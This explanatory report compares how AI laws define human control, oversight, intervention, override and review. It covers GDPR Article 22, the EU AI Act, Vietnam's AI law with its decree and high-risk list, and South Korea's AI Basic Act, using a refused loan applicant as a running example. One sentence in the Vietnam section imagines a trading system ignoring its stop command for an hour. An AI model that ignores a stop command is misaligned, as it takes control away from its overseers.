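# How AI laws outside the West define human control and meaningful intervention

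## What AI laws mean by human control

Human control, in AI law, means that people keep authority over what an AI system does and can change or end it. Legislators and ministries in Vietnam, South Korea, China, Brazil and several other countries have written this idea into statutes, decrees and drafts, which differ a good deal on who holds the authority, over which systems, and when. Much of their vocabulary comes from two European Union (EU) laws, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the national texts are hard to follow without knowing them.

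### Five powers over one loan refusal

A woman applies online for a loan. A scoring model rates her application, the score falls below the bank's threshold, and she receives a refusal within minutes. A legislature that wanted a person to control such decisions could require several quite different things.

A law could require **human approval**, meaning that a person must consent to a decision before it takes effect. A loan refusal, for example, would wait until a loan officer signed it. On paper this protects the applicant best, because no decision affects her until a person approves it. It also costs the most, because an officer has to handle every file.

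**Human oversight**, or supervision, means watching a system in operation with enough understanding to notice when it goes wrong. The officer follows the model's results and might notice that refusals from one postcode have doubled since Tuesday. She doesn't sign individual decisions, so the bank can comply with an oversight rule even if nobody looked at the applicant's refusal before it went out.

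Once the officer has seen the pattern, she needs the power of **intervention**, which means being able to change, pause or stop what the system is doing. She might switch the model off, or send every application from that postcode to a colleague. Without that power, her oversight is limited to observing the system. Stopping the system helps future applicants but doesn't reverse the refusals already made.

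To **override** a model is to replace or reverse a particular output. For example, an officer can turn a refusal into an offer while the model keeps running for everybody else.

**Human review** is a person's re-examination of a decision after it is made, often because the affected person asked for it. An affected person is anyone whose rights or interests the output affects, including the applicant, even though she never used the scoring model herself. Review guarantees her only a second look. If the reviewer cannot override the model, the bank can meet its obligation by refusing her again.

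A bank could meet a duty to have a stop function by giving one engineer a switch, and the applicant would never know. A duty to review complaints would affect her directly but might leave a faulty model running for years. The phrase "human control" in a statute therefore guarantees very little until the text shows which of these powers it means. It also matters who carries the duty, because the provider (the organisation that puts the system on the market under its own name) is the one that can build a stop function, while the deployer, here the bank, can hire somebody to use it.

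### What makes intervention meaningful

A person can take part in an automated process and do nothing except click. European data protection authorities addressed this in 2017 guidelines, which said that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review" (Rijo 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, says this requires someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office cites the European guidance for the same standard in reviews after the fact, where the reviewer needs "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". Guidance from ADGM, the Abu Dhabi financial free zone, follows the European test closely and warns against reviewers who "routinely" apply whatever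 the system recommends.

Lawyers and researchers usually list four conditions for human control: authority, information, competence and time. For the loan officer, authority means that she may grant a loan the model refused without permission from the team that runs the model. Information means that she sees the application, the score and the factors that lowered it. Competence means that she understands both lending and the model's known weaknesses. Time means that she has long enough to review each case. An officer with 400 refusals to check in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

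The regulators' definitions above include authority, competence and information but omit time. This gap matters because time is the easiest of the four for an employer to take away. The employer can assign more files without changing a job description or the compliance manual. Even an officer who has all four may defer to the score because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it.

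The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group named after a treaty provision on the review of new weapons, brought it into use in 2013, and governments took it up in United Nations talks in Geneva from 2014. The phrase appealed partly because it was vague enough for states that disagreed about a ban to support it. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". The weapons debate concerns what people do before and during an attack, because nobody can reverse a missile strike after a complaint. Civilian laws, such as rules for banks, can also rely on review afterwards.

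The underlying idea appeared much earlier in civilian law. Rijo traces it to a French statute of January 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed human behaviour. A 1995 EU directive broadened the rule, and the GDPR retained it.

### GDPR Article 22: decisions without a person

Article 22 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right applies only when no human has real involvement in the decision. The regulation's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human involved.

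Paragraph 2 allows such solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them and lays down safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on contract or consent, paragraph 3 requires it to offer at least "human intervention", a chance for the person to express a point of view, and a way to contest the decision. Paragraph 4 allows these decisions to use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest, and requires safeguards in either case.

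The "human intervention" in paragraph 3 is what the vocabulary above calls human review. It happens after the decision, and the affected person initiates it. In the AI Act, intervening means acting on a system while it runs. Anyone comparing national laws in translation has to check which meaning the drafter intended.

Most disputes are about the word "solely". If an officer weighs other factors and then decides, the model has only made a recommendation and Article 22 does not apply. A bank can therefore avoid the article by adding a person, but only if that person has a real part in the decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held, as Rijo explains, that a credit score can itself be the automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. In such cases, a bureau cannot avoid the rule by arguing that it only produces a number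 and the lender decides. In February 2025 the same court ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit that claim to an authority or a court instead of simply refusing to explain. This matters to the applicant as much as the right to contest, since she can hardly contest reasoning she has never seen.

In the largest recent case, which did not involve lending, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. Its French counterpart, CNIL, announced the fine in August 2026 in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber's systems had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in those decisions. Uber disputes part of this. According to a news report carried by Euronext, the company maintains that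 fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. The dispute over permanent deactivations is about whether a person was involved at all, which is easier to determine than whether a person who was involved did enough.

There is also an older disagreement about what kind of rule Article 22 is. Its use of the word "right" could mean that a decision stands until somebody objects, but the data protection authorities read it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. Britain has since moved away from prohibition, and from 5 February 2026 its law permits significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, except where they involve sensitive data.

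EU lawmakers are also considering changes to the GDPR, but the 2016 text still applies for now. Member state governments announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Rudl (2026) expects the European Parliament's position in February, followed by negotiations between Parliament and the Council. An earlier draft from the Council of the EU (2026), dated May, would make clear that a bank may rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision.

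### AI Act Article 14, clause by clause

While Article 22 protects a person against a decision, Article 14 of the AI Act regulates high-risk AI systems, which the Act puts under stricter duties because of the harm they could do. These include systems for credit assessment. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the article's five paragraphs as they stood on 27 July 2026.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can "effectively" oversee them throughout their use.

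*Paragraph 2* sets the purpose of oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers risks from both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", particularly those that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied.

Paragraph 3 scales the measures to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The provider can build a measure into the system where technically feasible, or identify one for the deployer to carry out. Either kind may be enough, so a company that sells scoring software to a bank can leave a fair part of the human control to the bank's procedures.

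*Paragraph 4* is the core. The people assigned to oversight must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state through a "stop" button or something similar.

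Points (a) to (c) describe oversight and overlap with the conditions of information and competence. Point (d) describes override, and point (e) describes intervention. The paragraph lists abilities but does not specify when anyone must use them, so a bank whose staff can reverse any loan refusal but never do has not obviously broken it. The paragraph also does not require approval of individual decisions, and it gives the loan applicant no right to review.

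Paragraph 5 does require approval, but only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. Where EU or national law treats this rule as disproportionate, it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, the settings in which a false match can do the most damage.

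Paragraph 4 does not mention authority, but Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article mentions time, though one could argue that an officer who has 72 seconds per file is not overseeing the system "effectively".

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. These include systems used in credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices,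 has until 2 August 2028.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider whose system meets the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the Act, which makes the conformity assessment (the check before use, by the provider or an outside body, that a system meets the legal requirements) far more predictable. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline with an update from October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Countries that took their wording from Article 14 have therefore adopted a text that no regulator has yet enforced, and some of them may find out what it means in practice before the EU does.

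### Statutes, decrees, policies and bills

The same wording on human control can be legally binding on a company or only advisory, depending on the document it appears in. The national texts come in four main kinds.

A *framework statute* is a binding law, passed by the legislature, that often states principles and leaves the detail to the government. If the statute requires only that people remain in control of AI, a company may have a duty that nobody can yet define.

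An *implementing decree* fills that gap. Ministers or a president issue it under a power granted by the statute, and it is binding as long as it stays within that power. The EU counterpart is the implementing act, which Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) describes as an instrument the Commission uses to set technical or practical rules under authority from legislation. Decrees rank below statutes but often matter more to a company's lawyers, because they settle which systems count as high-risk and what an overseer must be able to do. A government can also replace a decree without a vote in parliament.

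*Policy documents* include strategies, ethical principles and guidelines. A company does not break the law merely by ignoring one, but they still affect how a statute is applied when they come from the body that enforces it. For example, the word "meaningful" does not appear in Article 22, but regulators have applied it since the 2017 guidelines on that article introduced it.

A *bill* has no legal force, even after one chamber of a parliament approves it. It may still pass, change substantially or lapse. The same is true of the proposed GDPR amendments, even though the governments have agreed on them.

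"Non-Western" is a loose label for the countries whose texts follow. Here it means outside the EU, the United States and countries with closely related legal systems, such as Britain, Canada and Australia. It describes where a law was made and implies nothing about a country's culture or legal ancestry. Japan and South Korea, for instance, built much of their civil law on German models. The label fits Brazil least well, since Brazilian law descends from Portugal's, its data protection statute resembles the GDPR, and many Brazilians consider their country Western. Others place it with the developing countries of the global South because of its economic position and colonial history. Whichever view is right, Brazil belongs in the comparison because its legislators are writing their own AI law outside the EU and the United States.

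## Vietnam: control over every AI decision, with human approval as the test of high risk

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence (Law 134/2025/QH15) on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. It is a framework statute, and the government has since filled two large gaps in it. Decree 142/2026, in force since 1 May, sets out how companies classify their systems and report incidents. Decision 33/2026, in force since 15 August, lists 46 kinds of high-risk system. All three texts are binding. The law does not cover AI used only for defence, security or cipher work.

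The law's principles cover everything an AI system decides or does. Its heavier duties apply only to high-risk systems, and under most entries on the high-risk list, a system qualifies only if no person checks its output. A company can therefore often avoid those duties by having a person check the output, so it matters what that person has to do.

### Control, oversight and the ability to intervene

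The central provision, Article 4(2) of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), requires people to keep control (*sự kiểm soát*) over every decision and act of an AI system, and the ability to intervene (*khả năng can thiệp*) in each. The same clause provides that AI serves people and does not replace their authority or responsibility.

The law's two English translations differ on human control. The Official Gazette's version, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law No. 134/2025/QH15 On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has "human control and intervention over all decisions and actions". The version on the government's news portal, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is marked "For reference only" and has "human oversight and the capacity of human intervention".

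Each translation gets only half of the phrase right. The Gazette translators left out the word for ability, so their sentence could mean that a person must step into every decision, which would make automation pointless. The portal's translators kept the ability but changed control to oversight, which is a weaker duty because a bank can oversee a scoring model without being able to change what it does. Vietnamese has a separate word for supervision, *giám sát*. Article 7(4) lists supervision, intervention and control separately, and the portal's translators rendered *kiểm soát* there as "control". A company that relied on their version of Article 4(2) would underestimate its duty.

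Read in full, the principle is extremely broad. It has no risk threshold, so on a literal reading it covers spam filters as well as surgical robots. It covers acts as well as decisions, which matters for AI agents. In practice its scope is much narrower, because Article 4 states principles, and the specific duties to make control possible appear only in the articles on high-risk systems. The provider of a low-risk system has to explain itself only if an authority asks, which the authority may do only where there are signs that the system has violated the law or affected somebody's rights. An inspector could cite Article 4(2) against a low-risk system that nobody can stop, but would have to argue from the principle alone.

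### Who must make intervention possible

Article 14 assigns duties for high-risk systems to three parties, including providers and deployers. Providers must design the system so that people can supervise and intervene in it. Deployers must operate and supervise it within its classified purpose, scope and risk level, and make sure that people can intervene during use.

The law gives users obligations but no powers. It defines a user as anyone who interacts directly with a system or uses its output, which covers the loan officer and probably also the applicant filling in the online form. Users must follow the operating procedures, report incidents promptly to the deployer, and refrain from unauthorised interference that changes the system's features. The law uses the same Vietnamese word, *can thiệp*, for this interference and for intervention elsewhere. An officer who wants to stop the model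 therefore needs the bank's prior authorisation.

The Vietnamese article is shorter than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which lists five abilities for overseers. The statute mentions only supervision and intervention, not override or the competence, information and time an overseer would need. The provider's design duty also omits the word "control", which is prominent in Article 4(2). A bank could plausibly comply with a switch that turns the whole model off, even if nobody could correct an individual refusal.

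Article 7(4) prohibits anyone, inside or outside the company, from obstructing, disabling or falsifying the mechanisms for human supervision, intervention and control that the law provides for. An engineer who removes a stop function because it slows the system down would clearly violate it, as would a manager who fabricates records of checks.

The rule is harder to apply when a manager leaves the mechanism intact but gives the overseer no time to use it. An officer with 72 seconds per file can press the override button but has no realistic chance of finding a good reason to do so. The Vietnamese verb for disabling, *vô hiệu hóa*, means making something ineffective, so a prosecutor could argue that the workload itself breaks the rule. The argument seems reasonable, but it extends the provision beyond its obvious targets, sabotage and fraud.

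The law requires people to use their power to intervene in one situation, when a serious incident occurs. Under Article 12, developers and providers must then urgently fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. Deployers and users must record and report the incident. The authority can also order a suspension, a recall or a new assessment. These rules apply at every risk level, so they give Article 4(2) some force outside the high-risk tier, but only once something has gone seriously wrong or is about to.

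### Officials keep the decision, at least in law

Article 27 covers AI in state management and public services. Its second paragraph provides that AI systems do not replace the authority and responsibility of the official who decides. In the Vietnamese text, the next sentence makes officials responsible for how they consider and use the systems' results, which leaves them free to reject those results. The Gazette version reads as though officials had to follow the results, because it translates the sentence as decision-makers "shall review and use the results". The portal's translation is closer here, with decision-makers who "shall be held responsible" for reviewing and using the results.

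An agency that operates a high-risk system, or one with a significant effect on human rights, social justice or public interests, must also write an impact assessment. The assessment must cover the risks, the control measures and people's ability to supervise and intervene. The agency must publish it, except for state secrets, business secrets and personal data.

Article 27(2) is best understood as a rule that makes an official legally responsible for a decision, even one the official never saw, and not as a requirement that an official look at each case before the state acts. Article 42(2) of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), a draft law of 10 October 2025, prohibited fully automated state decisions that could directly affect people's rights, duties or lawful interests, unless a specialised law allowed them. The final statute contains no such prohibition.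 Decision 33 lists systems that approve or reject applications to the state with no official reviewing the result as high-risk, not as forbidden.

### What the October drafts offered

Article 4(2) of the same draft stated the general principle more bluntly. It required humans to keep control and bear final responsibility for every decision, act and consequence, from the design of a system through to its use. The final wording drops "final responsibility" and adds the ability to intervene. This makes the principle more precise, since an engineer can build and test a means of intervening, while "final responsibility" mainly helps a court decide whom to blame. But the final clause is also narrower, because it covers only decisions and acts, whereas the draft also made humans responsible for consequences.

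Article 16 of the draft also went further than the present Article 14. It required providers and deployers of high-risk systems to set up mechanisms for supervision, intervention and control, and to guarantee people the final say in cases that specialised laws specified. The statute does not include the guarantee of a final say.

The loan applicant's largest loss is the right to an explanation. Article 12(4) of the 10 October draft would have let a person affected by a high-risk system's decision ask for a reasonable explanation of how the system reached it, including the sources of the input data, how the data was processed and the grounds for the result. A version dated 6 October had included the right twice, once among the law's basic principles and once as a specific entitlement. The 10 October draft kept only the entitlement, and by December that had been removed too.

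The final law gives affected people public information instead. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must describe in functional terms what the system does and how it operates, and must warn of its risks. They do not have to disclose source code, detailed algorithms or parameters. A bank could meet this duty with one web page for all its customers. A loan applicant would learn that a model scores applications on income and payment history, but not which of her figures lowered her score. The AI law also does not entitle her to have a person review a refusal. The organisations that build and run AI systems exercise the human control required by Article 4(2), and the people affected have no way to invoke it.

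### Decree 142: human control as a measure of risk

The statute defines a high-risk system as one that can cause significant harm to life, health, lawful rights and interests, public interests or national security. This definition is too general for a company to apply with confidence. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) explains that lawmakers left many practical requirements to later rules.

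Article 8 of Decree 142 sets out the criteria. According to the law firm Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*, they fall under three headings:

- impact, which includes the possible damage, the degree of automation, how far the system supports the final decision, and people's capacity to supervise and intervene;
- the field of use, especially essential sectors and those tied to public interests;
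- scale, meaning the number of users and people affected, or the system's connection to critical infrastructure.

Under the AI Act, a system's use largely determines whether it is high-risk, and the duty to allow human oversight follows. Vietnam's impact criteria also make weak human control one of the reasons for classifying a system as high-risk, and the classification then brings a duty to make intervention possible. The two are compatible because a system can run with nobody approving its outputs, which raises its risk, and still have a stop function, which limits the damage.

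Article 8(2) of the decree contains exclusions, and Decision 33 gives them priority. A system is high-risk only if it may cause significant damage and no exclusion covers it, so a provider whose product matches an entry on the list should check the exclusions before classifying the product as high-risk.

Providers classify their own systems before use and, under Article 6, are legally responsible for the accuracy and truthfulness of the classification (Nam Dương, *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, Lao Dong). Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to establish and maintain a risk management system suited to the purpose, the scale of deployment and the level of risk (Nam Dương, *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*). A surgical robot in one hospital and a credit model in every branch of a bank therefore need different risk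 management systems.

Article 19 of the decree also requires providers to report severe incidents. The preliminary report is due within 72 hours if the incident is an emergency or involves a loss of control, and within five working days otherwise. If nobody can reach the provider, the deployer must report instead. A second report, on what the company did to fix the problem, is due within 15 days of the preliminary one.

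The 72 hours run from the moment the company confirms the incident. Viet An Law adds that a company must confirm as soon as it has enough initial information, without waiting for a full investigation. Filing a report isn't an admission of fault. The duty doesn't cover every loss of control. In Viet An Law's summary, an incident is severe if it causes death or serious injury, significant damage to property, a serious violation of rights, or severe disruption of public or essential services. A trading system that ignored its stop command for an hour but lost no money might not qualify. The statute's own definition is wider and includes events that only risk causing significant harm. Since a decree ranks below a statute, a cautious company would report such a near miss too.

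### The list of 46 systems

Companies were still waiting for the official list when Tilleke & Gibbins published their note on 5 June 2026. The Prime Minister of Vietnam issued it at the end of that month as *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Thuy Dung announced the decision on the government's news portal on 7 July, in *Gov't promulgates list of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (2026). It took effect on 15 August, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). Systems already in use have until 2027 to comply.

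Each entry has a name and a description that begins "Applicable only where". The conditions that follow matter far more than the name. For example, they exclude most lending algorithms from the entry "Artificial intelligence system automatically making decisions to extend credit", even though its name seems to cover them all.

| Sector | Entries | Apply only where a human check is missing | Need outside certification |
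|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethnic affairs and religion | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Healthcare | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Banking | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Judicial proceedings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Transport | 31 | 27 | 0 |
| **Total** | **46** | **33** | **6** |

The count of 33 depends a little on what qualifies as a human check. It includes two entries on airport vehicles and drones that apply when supervision is missing, one on collision avoidance that applies when pilot action is missing, and one on building violations near airports that applies when a site inspection is missing. In the other 29 entries, nobody approves, confirms, reviews or verifies the output. On either count, most entries on the list are defined by a missing human check.

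Transport is the largest category on the list, and aviation, with 25 entries, is the largest part of it. The allocation of boarding gates and the refuelling of aircraft have separate entries, but there are none for hiring, insurance or policing in general. The list reads as if several ministries each sent in their own.

The last column of the table concerns the conformity assessment, which covers the requirements of Article 14, including the ability to supervise and intervene. For 40 entries, the provider may carry out the assessment itself or hire an assessor. For the other six, a registered or recognised outside body must do it before anyone uses the system. Four of these are in ethnic affairs and religion: systems that make final decisions on who qualifies for ethnic policies, cut off benefits on suspicion of fraud, carry out budget allocations, or infer people's ethnicity or religion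 to apply administrative measures. The other two are a type of surgical robot and large-scale biometric identification in public interest lawsuits.

The AI law does not require outside certification for any transport system. The provider of a system that gives landing clearances without a controller's approval may assess its own product, although aviation law has its own certification procedures.

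### Credit and bank transfers

A credit system is high-risk under Decision 33 if it scores borrowers and makes the final decision to approve or reject a loan, the bank acts on that decision without independent approval by a credit officer, and the loan reaches a threshold set by the State Bank of Vietnam.

This entry might not cover the refused applicant. She may have asked for too little money, since a threshold based on loan size leaves out small borrowers, however much the loan matters to them. Or a credit officer may have signed the decision. In the English translation, the condition about the missing officer refers to decisions the bank uses directly for "granting credit or loan disbursement". A bank could have officers approve every loan it grants but send refusals automatically, without anyone reviewing them. Read literally, the entry would not cover that system, though a Vietnamese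 court might well read the phrase more broadly. Still, the conditions fit a concern about banks paying out large sums by mistake better than a concern about people whom a model turns away.

The entry for bank transfers covers systems that can automatically create, modify, confirm and approve transactions, where the value is high by the State Bank's standard and no human review, approval or oversight takes place before execution. This entry is easier to avoid than the credit entry because the three kinds of human involvement are alternatives, so any one of them seems to be enough to keep a system out of it. An employee watching a screen of outgoing transfers might count as oversight, even if the transfers leave too fast for her to read them.

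If a bank accepts the high-risk label and lets the system make payments without any human check, Article 14 still requires that people be able to intervene, though the statute does not specify how late that intervention can come. A stop button would prevent further transfers but would not recover money already sent. To let a person intervene in each payment, the bank would need to delay large transfers before they become final or arrange with the receiving banks to reverse them.

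### Surgical robots and air traffic control

The two healthcare entries, both on surgical robots, use human approval differently. One covers AI in robots that take part directly in surgery or guide it, and in autonomous robots that do a person's work. The layout makes it somewhat unclear whether a robot must fit both descriptions or only one. This entry doesn't mention approval, and the provider may assess its own product. The other covers robots that treat a patient's body on a doctor's order without a health professional confirming each adjustment of the settings, and these need outside certification.

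The manufacturer therefore avoids certification under the second entry only if it lets a professional confirm every adjustment during the procedure. A doctor's order at the start is not enough. A surgical robot with this feature can still be high-risk under the first entry. In that case, the human check leads to a lighter assessment, but Article 14's duties on design, logs and intervention still apply. This pair has the most sensible structure of all the entries that depend on human approval, because a surgeon's confirmation does not exempt the robot from the law altogether.

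The entries on air traffic control return to the simpler pattern. One covers systems that decide on aircraft separation, take-off and landing clearances, or flight routes without a controller's independent approval. Another covers systems that detect conflicting flight paths and act on them without a controller's approval. A third covers automatic instructions on routing and altitude, and expressly excludes systems that "merely provide recommendations or advisory alerts".

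The line between recommending and deciding is less clear in a control tower than in a statute. A busy controller who has seen a long run of good recommendations may accept the next one out of automation bias. The advisory system then determines where the aircraft go, even though it is not on the high-risk list. But the controller is trained and watches the traffic herself, so she has a chance to notice a bad recommendation, which a clerk working through a queue of files would not have.

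A human check could make some aviation systems less safe. Decision 33 lists AI collision avoidance systems that can manoeuvre an aircraft without pilot action. These systems are useful because they can act when the pilot is too slow. A manufacturer could take its product off the list by making the pilot confirm each manoeuvre, but this might delay the manoeuvre too long. Aviation regulators would hopefully refuse to certify the slower version, but the list by itself gives manufacturers an incentive to build it.

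### Entries that approval does not affect

The three education entries classify systems by their data, scale, use or effect on learners, whether or not a teacher approves the output. A system that gives learners study material under the curriculum is high-risk if it draws on uncontrolled data and operates on a large scale. A system that examines or assesses learners is high-risk if schools in the national system use the results as the official basis for grades or rankings. A system that monitors learners' behaviour is high-risk if it uses biometric data such as faces and gaze, or if it gives frequent automatic feedback that distresses learners or invades their privacy.

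This is plainly right for monitoring, because the harm to a child whom a camera watches all day happens before anyone makes a decision, so approving the decision can't prevent it. The same is true of incorrect study material. Examinations are harder to distinguish from credit. An exam system and a credit model both produce a score with serious consequences, and a person could approve either score. Yet an officer's approval takes the credit model off the list, while the exam system stays on it even with a teacher's approval.

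Systems that score applications to the state are treated even more inconsistently. In ethnic affairs, a system that scores and ranks files is high-risk when authorities base their own decisions on the scores, so it stays on the list even though an official decides. In the construction ministry's field, a system that scores files for licences and permits is high-risk only if it operates without independent review or approval by a competent person. The same software could therefore be high-risk in one office and unregulated in another. Perhaps the drafters thought that decisions about ethnic minorities needed more care, which would be a good reason, but the decision gives no reason for the difference.

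### Adding an approver

The example of a bank shows the effect of a human check. At first, the bank's model grants large loans automatically. The system is on the list, so the provider must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology and complete a conformity assessment before use. The provider must also manage risks, keep technical records and logs, control data quality, and design the system so that people can supervise it and intervene. State inspectors will check it periodically.

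The bank now adds a credit officer who must click "approve" before each loan decision takes effect. She handles 400 files a day and has never rejected the model's recommendation. Because an officer now approves each decision, the system is no longer on the high-risk list, and the duties of Article 14 no longer apply. It is probably low-risk, since the medium-risk tier covers systems that may mislead people about whether they are dealing with AI.

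Because the bank has a person approve each decision, it falls outside the rules that would have helped her do the job. No one has to design the software so that she can supervise it properly, or keep logs from which an inspector could see that she approves everything in a few seconds. Both requirements would apply if there were no approver. Vietnam therefore requires companies to make supervision possible mainly where they do not rely on a person to check each result.

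One argument against this escape is that the Decree 142 criteria might apply on their own, so that a provider would have to classify a harmful system as high-risk even if no entry on the list matched it. Viet An Law describes the list and the criteria one after the other, and Rahmat Lim & Partners also mentions classification by various factors. But the medium tier in Viet An Law's summary starts where the list ends, which suggests that the list determines which systems are high-risk and the criteria guide the Prime Minister in writing it. Even if providers had to apply the criteria themselves, an approval step would weigh against a high-risk classification, since the capacity for human intervention is one of the criteria.

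A better argument rests on the word "independent". The credit entry requires *independent* approval, and seven others require independent approval, review or verification. An inspector could hold that an officer who copies the model's answer hasn't approved it independently. European regulators similarly read "solely" in the GDPR so that token human involvement doesn't count. But Decision 33 doesn't define independence, and "independent" might mean only that the approver works for a different department. The other 25 entries that depend on a human check don't use the word.

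The entries set different requirements for the human checker. Many name a profession, such as a controller, a pilot or a licensed aeronautical engineer, which partly addresses authority and competence, but none of the entries mentions information or time. In two entries on ethnic affairs and religion, a review after the decision is enough, while the entry on suspending benefits requires verification before the measure takes effect. The oddest entry covers an aircraft refuelling system that decides how much fuel to load and when, without an engineer confirming the *type* of fuel. Confirming the type would apparently take the system off the list, even if the engineer never looked at the quantity.

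The test also creates a practical problem, because the provider classifies the system before use and the deployer inherits that classification, but the deployer decides whether anyone approves the outputs. A software company can honestly sell its credit model as low-risk because the manual requires an officer's signature. If the bank later drops that step to save money, it has to work with the provider to reclassify the system, because the change creates a higher risk. But few people outside the bank would know that it had dropped the step.

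### The case for the design

The approach is still reasonable for a regulator with few staff. Systems that act with no human check are a good place to start, because no one can catch an error before it takes effect. Although the officer in the example above is a poor safeguard against subtle bias, that officer is a fairly good safeguard against absurd results. If a model approves a loan a hundred times too large, even a tired officer will probably notice.

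The test is also easy to apply. An inspector can find out in an afternoon whether a bank's procedure includes an approval step, but it is much harder to judge whether the officer's oversight is "effective", the EU's term. A company can tell in advance whether its system counts as high risk.

Article 4(2) calls for human control over every AI decision, which no government could enforce system by system. Decision 33 gives companies a commercial incentive to provide some of that control, since hiring someone to approve decisions may cost less than a conformity assessment, record-keeping and regular inspections. Where approval would be too slow, a company can omit it and accept the heavier duties. Tools that only advise a professional remain free of paperwork, which matters because Vietnam wants its companies to adopt AI quickly.

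This case is strongest in aviation, where controllers, pilots and licensed engineers have professional duties apart from the AI law and good reason to take an approval seriously. It is weakest for loans and applications to the state, where there are many files, the approver may work to a quota, and a person harmed by a careless approval has no right to an explanation or a review. The government could narrow that gap without a new law from the National Assembly. Article 6(4) requires ministries to set detailed safety and deployment requirements for AI in their own sectors, and it does not prevent them from specifying how much time approvers must have, what information they must see, and how often someone should check whether they ever refuse approval.

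## South Korea: human supervision of high-impact AI

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI law on 26 December 2024. The law took effect on 22 January 2026, together with a presidential decree that adds some of the detail. The English text of a Ministry of Science and ICT press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), wrongly gives the start date as 26 January. Translators call the law either the AI Basic Act or the AI Framework Act because they translate the Korean word *gibonbeop* in both ways.

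Vietnam's law requires human control over every act of every AI system, but according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the Korean Act imposes no general duty of human oversight. A company has to provide human supervision only if its system is "high-impact", the Korean term for high-risk. Separate rules cover generative AI and the very largest models, and the Act doesn't apply to AI used only for defence or national security. The 2026 amendments to the Act and the decree dealt mainly with other matters, such as research institutes and the definition of training data.

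### Which systems are high-impact

The definition in Article 2 has two parts, and a system must meet both. In CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, high-impact systems "have the potential to significantly impact human life, safety, or fundamental rights". They must also operate in one of these areas:

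- energy supply, drinking water production, and nuclear materials and facilities;
- health care services, and medical devices;
- analysis of faces, fingerprints and other biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests;
- judgments or evaluations with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments;
- the main operation and management of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems;
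- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checks on who qualifies for a service;
- student assessment, from early childhood to secondary school.

The government can add areas by decree. It may not need to do so for insurance or dismissals, because the words "such as" in the fourth entry mean that it could already include them. The ministry's own glossary shortens that entry to hiring and loan review, which would make it harder for a worker dismissed by an algorithm to argue that the entry covers the dismissal.

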